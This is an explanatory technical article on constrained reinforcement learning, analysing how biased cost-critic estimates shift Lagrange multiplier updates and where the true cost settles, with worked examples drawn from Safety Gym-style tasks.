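# Cost critic estimation bias and its effect on Lagrange multiplier updates

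## Cost critics, cost budgets and the Lagrange multiplier

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the control software of a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or risk, and limits how much of it the agent may incur. Many algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight λ on cost. Training raises λ when the agent's expected cost appears to be above the limit and lowers it when the cost appears to be below. The algorithm has only an estimate of the expected cost, often from a neural network called a cost critic. If the critic's estimates are consistently too high or consistently too low, λ can settle at the wrong value.

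### The constrained decision process

The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. At each time step t the agent observes a state s_t and takes an action a_t. The environment returns a reward r_t and a cost c_t and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: it assigns a probability to each action in each state. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward under the policy and J_c(π) for the expected total cost. The problem is then to

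maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the cost budget, and a person picks it.

A discounted total multiplies each step's amount by γ^t before adding it, where t is the number of steps from now and the discount factor γ is just below 1, so later amounts count for less. An undiscounted total adds up the amounts from every step of an episode without this weighting. Papers often switch between the two. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) defines J_c with discounting but uses undiscounted episode costs in its experiments, where every episode has a fixed length. From here on, J_c means the undiscounted total, except where γ appears.

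A cost budget lets a designer specify the safety requirement directly. It also marks a point below which further reductions in cost add no useful safety. An alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe act, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can check in advance which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing.

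The standard example is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the benchmark released with Ray and colleagues' paper. A simulated robot (a point-like vehicle, a small car or a four-legged "Doggo") moves around an arena to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. It must avoid things such as hazard zones on the floor, fragile vases and moving "gremlins". Each episode has a new layout and lasts 1,000 steps. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, and Ray and colleagues set the budget at d = 25. A policy exactly on budget is therefore unsafe in 2.5% of its steps, on average.

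*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite, and the budget of 25 is still used. How much this budget constrains a policy depends on the task. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), policies with the best fixed multiplier incurred a cost of only about 5 per episode under a budget of 25 on a task where a point robot drives in circles. On a goal-reaching task with the same robot, tightening the budget from 25 to 10 cut the return of such policies from about 24 to about 6.

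### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into a single objective:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest L when λ is chosen to minimise L for each policy. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracketed term is positive, so increasing λ lowers L without limit. If a policy stays within the budget, the minimising λ leaves L equal to J_r. The max-min solution is therefore the policy with the highest J_r among those within the budget.

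λ sets how much reward each unit of cost cancels. At λ = 0.2, each unsafe step in Safety Gym cancels 0.2 units of reward. Choosing λ by hand is laborious. Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks and found that the best value varied greatly from task to task. Most algorithms therefore learn λ during training by alternating between two steps.

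The first step, the policy update, holds λ fixed and improves the policy on J_r − λJ_c. As *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) explains, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the modified reward r − λc. The budget d is absent from this objective because λd does not depend on the policy, so the budget can influence behaviour only through λ.

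The second step is the dual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)).

Here Ĵ_c is an estimate of the current policy's cost and η is a small step size. With η = 0.01 and d = 25, an estimate of 40 raises λ by 0.15, and an estimate of 20 lowers it by 0.05. The maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for being unsafe. The rule follows from the Lagrangian L. Its derivative with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so a step that lowers L moves λ in the direction of J_c − d.

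Stooke and colleagues point out that this update is a form of integral control. Apart from the cut-off at zero, λ is its starting value plus the sum of all past gaps between estimated cost and budget. It stops changing only when the estimate equals d, or at zero if the estimate stays below d. Convergence proofs usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so training may produce many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

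### How a cost critic learns

To improve the policy, an algorithm uses a cost critic to estimate the cost that follows each action, which may arrive hundreds of steps later. Some critics output Q_c(s, a), the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Others output V_c(s), the average of Q_c(s, a) over the actions the policy would take. The difference A_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − V_c(s) is the cost advantage, which is positive when an action costs more than the policy's average in that state. A reward critic estimates the same quantities for reward. Some earlier algorithms used one critic for reward and cost combined, but Stooke and colleagues use separate critics because λ may change rapidly, and each change alters the correct output of a combined critic.

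Temporal-difference learning trains the critic one transition at a time, without waiting for an episode to end. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, incurs cost c and arrives in s′, where the current policy would choose a′. The training target is

y = c + γQ_c(s′, a′),

and the algorithm adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between Q_c(s, a) and y. If the critic predicts 3.0 for the present step, the step costs 1, the prediction for the next step is 2.5 and γ = 0.99, then the target is 3.475 and the present prediction moves up. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, train their critic with this loss, and compute the target from a slowly updated copy of the network to keep it steady. Building a target out of the critic's own prediction is bootstrapping. It makes learning fast, and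 it also passes an error in one state on to the states that lead there.

On-policy algorithms, most commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), make these updates using only data the current policy has just collected. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), keep old transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them, so they need much less interaction with the environment. But the stored states and actions come from earlier policies, while the critic has to predict the cost of the current one. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) regard this mismatch as an inherent source of error in off-policy cost estimates.

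### One estimate, two jobs

Training uses the cost estimate in two places, one of which is the policy update. PPO-type algorithms weight actions by the combined advantage A_r − λA_c, as in the listing for the PPO variant in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). SAC-type algorithms add λQ_c(s, a) to the policy's loss, so the gradient of Q_c pushes the policy towards actions with lower predicted cost. The update depends only on differences in predicted cost between actions, so adding 10 to every prediction in a state changes neither the cost advantage nor the gradient.

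The dual update subtracts the cost budget d from the estimated cost, so the size of the estimate matters. Wu and colleagues point out that a reward estimate far from the truth can still improve the policy if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas the dual update compares cost with an absolute threshold. An estimate on the wrong side of that threshold moves λ in the wrong direction. Hogewind and colleagues call the critic's bias "doubly important" when the same critic is used for both the policy update and the dual update.

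The two jobs lead to two kinds of error. In a level error, the critic gets the size of the cost wrong, and in an ordering error, it wrongly predicts which of two actions costs more. In an example with invented numbers, a robot goes around a hazard half the time and cuts through it the other half, with d = 25 and no discounting.

| | True future cost | Critic with a level error | Critic with an ordering error |
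|---|---|---|---|
| Go around | 26 | 16 | 31 |
| Cut through | 34 | 24 | 29 |
| Average | 30 | 20 | 30 |

The critic with the level error still assigns going around the lower cost, by the correct margin of 8. But if the dual update uses that critic's average, λ falls even though the policy is 5 over budget. With the ordering error, the average is exactly right and λ rises as it should, but each rise pushes the policy harder towards cutting through. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) constructs an extreme version, a one-step problem in which the cost predictor fails to detect an unsafe action. λ then grows without limit and the policy stays unsafe, because no change to the policy lowers the predicted cost.

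Estimation bias, written b, is the expected estimate minus the true value:

b = E[Ĵ_c] − J_c.

Negative b means underestimation and positive b means overestimation; the critic with the level error in the table has b = −10. The same sign convention applies to a critic's prediction for a single state. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) plots the difference between the predicted and true values during training, taking the true value to be the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on safety rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, also includes a bias term in its convergence proof. The proof takes the expected signal to the multiplier to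 be (J_c − d) + b and assumes only that b is bounded. Unlike random noise, which moves λ up at one update and down at another, a bias of constant sign pushes λ in the same direction every time.

### Two signals for the multiplier

Algorithms obtain Ĵ_c in one of two ways. A critic-driven dual update averages the cost critic's outputs over a batch of states. Hogewind and colleagues describe a 2021 algorithm of this type, which averages predictions over states sampled from the replay buffer. An episode-cost dual update instead averages the total cost measured in recent episodes. Stooke and colleagues and Hogewind and colleagues use undiscounted episode costs to update the multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also averages measured costs, but discounts them first. All three methods still use the cost critic to update the policy.

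### How cost estimates came under suspicion

Early work on Lagrangian methods in deep reinforcement learning paid little attention to bias in the cost estimate. Chen Tessler and colleagues published a convergent actor-critic version in 2018. A year later, Ray and colleagues reported that Lagrangian baselines enforced the budget more or less reliably. Averaged over 18 environments, PPO with a multiplier ended training with a normalised violation of 0.026, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. Stooke and colleagues attributed the violations they saw during training to oscillation and overshoot in λ. Concern about critic bias arose with off-policy learning. In 2022, Hogewind and colleagues found that this bias was enough to prevent their agent from learning safe policies when the critic's estimates were used to update the multiplier. In 2024, Wu and colleagues measured severe underestimation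 in SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, alongside poor constraint satisfaction. Gao and colleagues then found underestimated costs in on-policy training, both in constrained policy optimization, a trust-region method without a learned multiplier, and in the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. They identified this underestimation as a key factor in constraint violations.

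## How an error in the cost estimate moves the multiplier

A cost estimate that is always too low pushes λ down. A smaller λ lets the policy incur more cost, which raises the estimate. λ stops falling when the estimate reaches the budget, but by then the true cost is above the budget.

### Where the true cost settles

Write J for the true cost of the current policy, and suppose the estimate averages J + b. The average change in λ at one update is then η(J + b − d). If λ has settled at a value above zero, this change must be zero, so

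J + b = d, which gives J = d − b.

With d = 25, the lasting true cost is 35 if the critic underestimates by 10 (b = −10) and 15 if it overestimates by 10. These values follow from the update rule and hold for any step size at which λ settles, assuming the estimate and the budget are in the same units.

A critic with constant bias b gives the same multiplier updates as an accurate critic with the budget d − b, because J + b − d = J − (d − b). The algorithm still solves a well-posed problem, but with a different budget from the one intended.

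Some critics err in proportion to the cost, so that the estimate is mJ for some factor m. The same reasoning gives mJ = d, or J = d/m. With a limit of 25, a critic that reports half the true cost leads to a true cost of 50. The size of this critic's error changes as the policy's cost changes during training. Its estimate is 12.5 too low for a policy that costs 25, but 25 too low for the policy that training ends with.

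To find λ and the reward as well, we need to know the best reward attainable at each cost J. Suppose it is 10√J. A policy update that runs to completion maximises 10√J − λJ, whose derivative is 5/√J − λ, so the policy settles where λ = 5/√J, or J = 25/λ².

| Bias b | Estimated cost | True cost | λ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| −10 | 25 | 35 | 0.85 | 59.2 |
| +10 | 25 | 15 | 1.29 | 38.7 |

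Suppose training has settled at the values in the first row, with η = 0.01, when the critic starts to underestimate the cost by 10. The estimate drops to 15, λ falls to 0.90, and the policy adapts, raising its true cost to 30.9. The next estimate is 20.9, which lowers λ to 0.86 and raises the true cost to 33.9. One more update brings the true cost to 34.8, after which little changes. In all three rows, λ looks settled and the estimated cost equals the budget, so they can only be distinguished by measuring the true cost.

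λ does not indicate the direction of the error either. A critic that halves every cost also halves the differences in cost between actions, so the policy maximises 10√J − 0.5λJ. At equilibrium the true cost is 50, twice the budget, yet λ is 1.41, which is higher than the correct value of 1.

Spoor and colleagues found that cost fell as λ rose on all eight of their tasks, as assumed here. They also trained with learned multipliers under budgets of 25 and 10. Overestimating cost by 15 under a budget of 25 is equivalent to training with a budget of 10, so these runs show how much that bias could reduce reward, which depends on the task. On the goal-reaching task, the lower budget cut the average return about as sharply as it did with fixed multipliers, but on the circling task it made almost no difference (41.8 against 42.4).

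The PID update of Stooke and colleagues adds two terms to the running sum of cost errors, one for the current error and one for the recent rise in cost. These terms damp oscillations, but they don't correct the bias in the estimate. The running sum still changes until the estimated cost equals d, so the true cost still settles at d − b.

Nor does λ have to settle for the bias to take effect. *On the Convergence Time of Dual Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Programs* (2015) proves that λ at a later time is at least its earlier value plus the step size times the sum of the constraint errors in between. Putting biased estimates into this inequality and dividing by the number of updates T gives

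average true cost ≤ d − (average bias) + (λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT), where λ_0 and λ_T are the first and last values of λ.

If λ never reaches zero, the two sides are equal, apart from random noise in the estimates. In the example, if λ moves from 1 to 0.85 over 1,000 updates, the average true cost is 34.98. The average cost approaches d − b as long as λ stays bounded, even if it keeps oscillating.

### When the bias depends on the policy

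A critic's error usually changes as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues, for instance, are most concerned about underestimation in high-cost regions. Let b(J) be the bias at true cost J. An equilibrium is any J at which J + b(J) = d. There is at most one such point if the estimate always rises with the true cost. This requires the slope of b(J) to stay above −1, so each extra unit of true cost must add less than one unit of underestimation.

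If that condition fails, the outcome can depend on where training starts. Suppose a critic has bias b(J) = −J²/180 for costs up to 180. Its estimate equals 25 at true costs of 30 and 150. Between the two, the estimate is above 25, so λ rises and the cost comes down to 30. Above 150, the estimate is below 25 and keeps falling as the true cost grows, so λ falls and the cost rises further. In the 10√J example, a cost of 150 corresponds to λ = 0.41. A run that starts with λ above 0.41 ends at a cost of 30, slightly over budget, but if λ starts below 0.41, it falls to zero and the penalty disappears.

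A unique equilibrium can still be unstable. Suppose λ deviates from equilibrium by a small amount x and the policy adapts fully between updates. After one update, the deviation is x(1 − ηsk), where η is the step size, s is the change in the estimate per unit of true cost, and k is the fall in true cost per unit of λ. The deviation shrinks only if ηsk is between 0 and 2. In the example, k = 50/λ³, which at equilibrium is 50 for the accurate critic and 83 for the critic that underestimates by 10. With η = 0.03 and a constant bias (s = 1), deviations halve at each update with the accurate critic but grow by about half with the biased one. Underestimation lowers the equilibrium λ to a point where cost responds more strongly to λ, making this step size too large.

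*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves a related condition for a different multiplier rule, which recomputes λ for each batch with a quadratic penalty on large values. The proof multiplies two sensitivities: how far the best policy moves when λ changes, and how far λ moves when the policy changes. If their product q is below 1, the equilibrium is unique, and training with persistent errors in the critic or the multiplier ends up within a bounded distance of it. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − q), which is 2 at q = 0.5 and 10 at q = 0.9. The theorem covers only policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state, so it does not apply to the paper's experiments with neural networks.

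### When no equilibrium exists

Sometimes no policy has an estimated cost equal to the budget. Suppose that, in the example, reward stops increasing at a cost of 60, so a policy trained without a penalty costs 60. A critic that reports 40% of the true cost estimates this policy's cost at 24, just inside the budget. The formula d/m gives a true cost of 62.5, which no trained policy reaches. Starting from λ = 1, the multiplier falls by 0.01 at each update and reaches zero after 100 updates. Training then applies no penalty, and the policy costs 60. The multiplier should also be zero when the reward-maximising policy is safe, so λ alone does not show whether the policy is safe.

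The opposite failure occurs when the estimate is above the budget for every policy. If b = +30, even a policy that never does anything unsafe has an estimated cost of 30. λ then rises without limit, by at least 0.05 per update, or at least 50 over 1,000 updates. The policy gives up nearly all its reward to reduce a cost that is already close to zero.

Convergence proofs rule this out by assuming the Slater condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with a margin δ > 0. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh et al., 2025) caps the multiplier at 2/δ. Overestimating the cost by b reduces the estimated margin to δ − b. If b exceeds even the safest policy's margin, no finite multiplier can bring the estimate down to the budget. A cap stops λ from growing without limit, but λ then stays at the cap and the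 policy remains too cautious.

### Temporary bias and random noise

Each update adds to λ, so a bias still affects λ after the critic has corrected itself. While λ stays above zero, errors b_1, b_2, … contribute η(b_1 + b_2 + …) to it. With η = 0.01, five updates with a bias of −10 contribute −0.5. After that, λ rises again only when estimated costs exceed the budget, and if the critic is now accurate, true costs must exceed it too.

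If λ eventually returns to its starting value without touching zero, its changes must add up to zero, so the total excess of true cost over budget equals the sum of the underestimates. In this case the total is 50 units, which could be ten updates at 5 over budget. How quickly the policy responds affects when the excess occurs, but not how large it is. *On the rate analysis of inexact augmented Lagrangian schemes for convex optimization* (2015) obtains a compatible result for optimisation problems whose constraints contain a misspecified parameter. The multipliers stay bounded, and the bound contains an extra term that disappears if the true parameter is known from the start.

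An algorithm can also reduce the influence of old errors by shrinking λ at every update. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, analyse an update that multiplies λ by 1 − ημ before adding the new term, where μ is a small positive constant, and prove that the influence of past errors then decays geometrically. With η = 0.01 and μ = 0.5, the shrinkage alone halves the effect of an old error in about 138 updates. It also moves the equilibrium, because setting the average change to zero now gives J = d − b + μλ. Even an accurate critic would leave the example policy at a cost of about 25.5, and a lasting bias would still shift the cost by roughly its full amount.

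Random errors with an average of zero cancel over time while λ stays above zero, and the average true cost stays at the budget. When λ is near zero, the errors no longer cancel, because the floor at zero cuts off downward steps but not upward ones.

Suppose the reward-maximising policy has a cost of 20 and the budget is 25, so the correct multiplier is zero. Let the cost estimate be 35 or 5 with equal probability, which is correct on average. With η = 0.01, an estimate of 35 raises λ by 0.1. An estimate of 5 lowers it by 0.2, or to zero if λ is already below 0.2. If the policy's cost stays at 20, λ averages 0.16 in the long run, so an unbiased estimate produces a penalty that the policy does not need. The effect is smaller if the policy reduces its cost in response or if the step size is smaller.

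### What convergence proofs say about inexact estimates

Proofs for primal-dual methods, which update a policy and a multiplier together, often show constraint violations shrinking to zero. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that, for policies with a separate probability for every action in every state, the average violation after T updates is at most of order 1/T^(1/4). This bound has no term for a persistent error in the cost estimate.

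Work on general convex optimisation shows the effect of such an error. In the bound from *Computational Complexity of Inexact Gradient Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2013), one part shrinks as the number of updates grows, while the other stays at a constant multiple of the error in each update. *Rate analysis of inexact dual first order methods* (2013) bounds the constraint violation as well as the error in the multiplier's objective. *Primal-dual ε-Subgradient Method for Distributed Optimization* (2021) reports that inexact updates generally lead to a suboptimal solution, and proves stronger convergence only if the accumulated error is not too large. A constant bias cannot meet that condition because its sum grows with every update, though a temporary bias can.

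Lu and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to constrained reinforcement learning. Without the shrinkage factor, their bound contains the average size of the errors multiplied by the width of the range allowed for λ. They consider errors from a policy that has not fully adapted to the current λ, and they assume that the policy's cost is known exactly. However, the lemma uses only the size of each error, so it should also cover a critic's bias.

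These bounds are a poor guide to safety in a particular run because they mostly concern the dual objective, the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given λ. In the 10√J example, this objective is 25/λ + 25λ. Its minimum is 50, at λ = 1, and it is only 50.7 at the biased equilibrium of λ = 0.85. The dual objective is therefore only 1.4% above its minimum when the cost is 40% over budget. This gap is consistent with the theory, since Lu and colleagues bound the violation by the square root of the dual error times a constant that can be large. The bounds also ignore the sign of an error, so they can't be used to predict whether the policy will be unsafe or too cautious. The equilibrium formula J = d − b gives both the direction and the size of the cost's deviation from the budget.

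*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) studies training from a fixed dataset, where the multiplier has to rely on critics. Its algorithm is guaranteed to produce a policy that satisfies the constraints approximately, or exactly if it is given a sufficiently strict threshold. This works because, in the equilibrium formula, a stricter threshold offsets the critic's underestimate of the cost. If b = −10, using a budget of 15 in the update leads to a true cost of 25.

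### Order and absolute value

Wu and colleagues argue that reward estimates need only rank actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate on the wrong side of the limit d moves λ in the wrong direction. The next policy update uses this λ as its penalty weight, so the error affects the policy even if the critic ranks actions correctly.

Once λ is above zero, the sizes of the differences between reward estimates matter as well as their order, because the policy weighs reward against cost. Suppose one action has 2 more reward and 3 more cost than another. At λ = 1, the lower-cost action is better. A reward critic that doubles every value still ranks the rewards correctly, but it makes the higher-cost action look better. Doubling λ corrects a uniform doubling of the rewards, but no single λ can correct a critic that inflates some rewards more than others.

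The claim about cost estimates is exact, but only within a limited range. With b = −10, λ moves in the wrong direction when the true cost is between 25 and 35. Outside that range, it moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The range is very important because the dual update is designed to bring the cost close to the budget.

Wu and colleagues also write that a slight error can make λ completely wrong, because the best λ for a fixed policy is infinite if the estimated cost exceeds d and zero otherwise. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same jump, from zero to the largest allowed value, and notes that it occurs even with exact costs. The ordinary dual update takes small steps while the policy adapts, so it need not jump. If the equilibrium is stable, a small constant error produces a small lasting error in cost. In the 10√J example, a bias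 of −1 leads to a true cost of 26 and a multiplier of 0.98.

With these qualifications, the argument applies fully to critic-driven dual updates. Wu and colleagues' own algorithm uses such an update. Hogewind and colleagues' agent that failed to learn safe policies also used one, and established techniques for reducing critic bias did not solve the problem.

When λ is updated from measured episode costs, a constant offset in the critic's estimates no longer affects λ, nor does it affect the policy update. A uniform scale error is also harmless in the long run. If the critic halves every cost, the example settles at λ = 2 and a true cost of exactly 25, because the multiplier compensates for the underestimate.

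Errors that differ between situations still do damage, but of another kind. Suppose the arena has two zones, and the best reward in each zone is 7.07 times the square root of the cost incurred there. The ideal policy incurs 12.5 in each zone and earns 50. Now let the critic be accurate in the first zone and report half the true cost in the second. At any λ, the policy incurs four times as much cost in the second zone as in the first. The total then depends on the signal that λ follows:

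| Signal for λ | Cost in first zone | Cost in second zone | Total cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate | 8.3 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 61.2 |
| Measured cost | 5 | 20 | 25 | 47.4 |

The policy goes far over budget when the multiplier is updated from the critic's estimate. Using measured costs instead makes the policy meet the budget exactly, but it loses 2.6 units of reward because it incurs the permitted cost in the wrong states.

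Updating λ from measured costs does not help if the critic ranks actions in the wrong order, because each rise in λ then pushes the policy toward actions with higher cost, which raises λ again. In the proof by Xu and colleagues, λ follows an average of observed costs and the critic affects only the policy update. Their bound on the average violation still includes the critic's approximation error, and it does not guarantee zero violation however long training lasts. This bound is consistent with the equilibrium formula, because a poor critic can drive λ to its cap, where it can no longer respond to further violations.

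Gao and colleagues found underestimated costs in the PID Lagrangian method. In the version that Stooke and colleagues describe, λ follows measured episode costs, so a constant underestimate by the critic could not have lowered λ. If the critic caused the violations in that method, it must have done so through the policy update.

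## Underestimation from choosing actions by a noisy critic

A cost critic can be right on average across all actions and still underestimate the cost of the policy it guides. Its predictions are too high for some actions and too low for others. Training a policy to lower its predicted cost shifts it towards the actions whose cost is underestimated, so the actions it takes tend to cost more than the critic predicts. The winner's curse in auctions is a similar effect, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

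### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the critic's prediction for each action a is the true cost Q(a) plus a random error e(a) that averages zero. Then

E[min_a (Q(a) + e(a))] ≤ min_a Q(a).

The lowest prediction is, on average, no higher than the lowest true cost, because it can't exceed the prediction for the action that truly costs least, and that prediction is correct on average. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, described the corresponding effect for rewards, where an agent that always picks the highest prediction overestimates the reward it will receive. Wu et al. and Gao et al. apply the argument to costs.

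If two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the lower of its two predictions averages 10 − 2/√π, or about 8.9. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction averages about 6.9. As *Maxmin Q-learning* explains for rewards, more actions make it more likely that one estimate is extreme by chance.

Thrun and Schwartz give an exact formula for errors spread evenly between −u and u. With n equally good actions, the average error in the selected prediction is u(n − 1)/(n + 1), before discounting. For costs, if u = 3, the selected prediction underestimates the cost by an average of 1 with two actions and about 2.5 with ten. They also show that the effect is largest when the actions are equally good and disappears when the best action is better by so much that errors cannot change the choice.

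When the gap between the actions' true costs is moderate, the inequality understates the bias. Suppose the second action in the normal example costs 12 instead of 10. The lower prediction averages 9.6, only 0.4 below the lowest true cost. But the errors make the policy choose the higher-cost action 24% of the time, so the true cost of the chosen action averages 10.5. The critic therefore underestimates it by 0.9 on average. The dual update should use the cost of the actions the policy takes, so 0.9 is the bias that matters for λ.

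Two features of real algorithms weaken the effect. First, neural networks tend to make similar errors for similar actions, and an error shared by all actions cannot influence the choice between them. If the two equal actions' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the deficit shrinks from 1.1 to 0.36. Second, SAC keeps its policy partly random. If the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−predicted cost/2), instead of always taking the lower prediction, the deficit falls to about 0.73.

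### How bootstrapping accumulates the error

If the policy favours the next action a′ because the critic underestimates its cost, the training target c + γQ_c(s′, a′) is too low. The critic then learns to underestimate the cost of the current action also, and the error spreads to the targets for earlier states.

Suppose selection lowers every target by 0.05. The total deficit D stops growing when D = 0.05 + γD, which gives

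D = 0.05/(1 − γ).

The deficit grows to 5 at γ = 0.99, a hundred times the error in a single target, but only to 1 at γ = 0.95. If the critic updates every state once per round, the deficit at γ = 0.99 takes 69 rounds to reach half its final size.

A policy exactly on the Safety Gym budget incurs an average cost of 0.025 per step, which adds up to a discounted cost of about 2.5 over a long episode. A deficit of 5 would make the critic predict a negative total, but the true total can't be negative because no cost is below zero. Even a deficit of 0.005 per target, only 0.2% of the prediction it comes from, would grow to 0.5, a fifth of the true value.

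Thrun and Schwartz saw impossible values of this kind with rewards. They trained a simulated robot with five actions to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The largest possible reward was 1, but one type of network frequently learned values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more. The method that worked best on this task failed completely once γ reached 0.98.

The calculation assumes that selection adds the same error at every update, but experience partly corrects this error. When the policy takes an action because its predicted cost is too low, the agent observes the real costs, and training on them raises the prediction. The correction is slower in off-policy learning because new transitions are only a small part of the replay buffer. Wu and colleagues also expect off-policy critics to have larger errors to begin with. In the example with normal errors, doubling the standard deviation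 doubles the deficit.

Gao and colleagues point out that overestimates spread less than underestimates through the critic's updates, because the policy tends to avoid actions with high predicted costs. This avoidance also means the agent collects little new data about those actions, so an overestimate can persist.

### Measuring the bias with test episodes

Researchers measure a critic's bias b by running the current policy in test episodes, without training it, and subtracting the average discounted cost from the critic's prediction.

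Wu and colleagues tested SAC with a Lagrange multiplier on two tasks, using 100 test episodes for each measurement. They trained for 200,000 steps on PointButton2, a Safety Gym task in which a robot has to press the correct button while avoiding obstacles, and for 150,000 steps on the other task. They show the severe underestimation only as curves and don't give numbers for its size.

Gao and colleagues averaged 1,000 episodes per measurement and found consistent underestimation in several environments, with both constrained policy optimization (CPO) and the PID Lagrangian method. They too plot the bias without giving numbers. Their training runs lasted 10 million steps, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so a single measurement could take a million steps, a tenth of a training run. The method is therefore useful for research but requires too many steps to correct the multiplier routinely.

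The number of episodes determines how small a bias the test can detect. If the discounted cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 5, the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.5. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error falls to 0.16. A test with 100 episodes could not distinguish an underestimate of 0.3 from noise.

The prediction and the measurement must also refer to the same states. An episode's total cost is measured from its first state, so it should be compared with the critic's prediction for that state. The critic's average prediction over states in a replay buffer could differ from the measured total even if every prediction were correct.

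Another option is to compare the critic's predictions with measured costs at every step of a test episode, but the measured totals are too low because they leave out costs after the episode ends. With 100 steps left and γ = 0.99, a policy with a steady cost incurs only about 63% of the discounted total it would incur if it continued forever. Averaged over all the steps of a 1,000-step episode, the shortfall is about 10%. If the critic predicts costs beyond the time limit, this shortfall makes it appear to overestimate, which can hide some underestimation.

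Wu et al. and Gao et al. both use discounted costs as the ground truth, so their tests cannot detect a mismatch between a discounted critic and an undiscounted episode budget. A critic could show no bias in either test and still give the dual update a cost estimate that is not comparable to the budget.

### Why the explanation fits on-policy critics less well

Gao and colleagues explain the underestimation with the minimisation inequality. They start with Q-learning, where the training target includes the lowest predicted cost in the next state. They then extend the argument to algorithms with a separate policy network, using a result from TD3, an off-policy algorithm designed to counter overestimated rewards.

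The result compares two small policy updates, one that follows the critic's predictions and one that follows the true costs. Write Q̂ for predicted cost, Q for true cost, π̂ for the policy after the first update and π for the policy after the second. On average over states,

Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂).

The first inequality holds because π̂ comes from the update that lowers predicted cost most, and the last holds because π comes from the update that lowers true cost most. The middle inequality assumes that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π on average. Together, the three inequalities imply that the critic underestimates the cost of π̂. The assumption can fail, for example when the critic overestimates the cost of every action by 3, and then the result does not apply.

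The on-policy algorithms that Gao and colleagues tested also lack the step that causes the bias in Q-learning. Their algorithm listing shows a critic for V_c(s) trained on freshly collected trajectories, with targets that contain no minimum over actions. If an error makes an action's estimated cost too low, the policy takes that action more often, but the next batch of data includes its real costs. Thrun and Schwartz likewise expected that targets with more observed rewards would reduce overestimation.

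Selection can still bias an on-policy algorithm's cost predictions in another way. CPO uses a batch of data to predict how a policy change will affect cost, and uses the same batch to choose the change. Random errors in the batch can therefore make the new policy look safer than it is. This could explain some constraint violations, but not why V_c underestimates the cost of the policy that produced its training data.

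A critic may also underestimate cost because it adapts too slowly to a changing policy. If the critic closes 10% of the gap between its prediction and the true cost in each round of training, while the true cost rises by 0.2 per round, the prediction settles at 0.2/0.1 = 2 below the true cost. Early in training, costs may rise as the policy learns to earn more reward, and a new network's predictions often start near zero, so the critic would underestimate for both reasons.

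Slow tracking does not fully explain the results either. If the policy's cost fell by 0.2 per round, the same critic would overestimate it by 2. Gao and colleagues report consistent underestimation, so lag alone could explain their results only if costs kept rising for most of training. Rare costs and the use of GAE are other possible causes.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained two cost critics for the PID Lagrangian method and used the higher of the two predictions. This reduced the underestimation on two goal-reaching tasks but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining bias to slow adaptation, which leaves the two networks' errors correlated. The result is consistent with this explanation, because two critics that lag behind the same policy share an error that taking the higher prediction cannot remove. The partial improvement is not evidence that action selection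 caused the original bias, because taking the higher of two noisy predictions raises the estimate whatever the cause of the bias.

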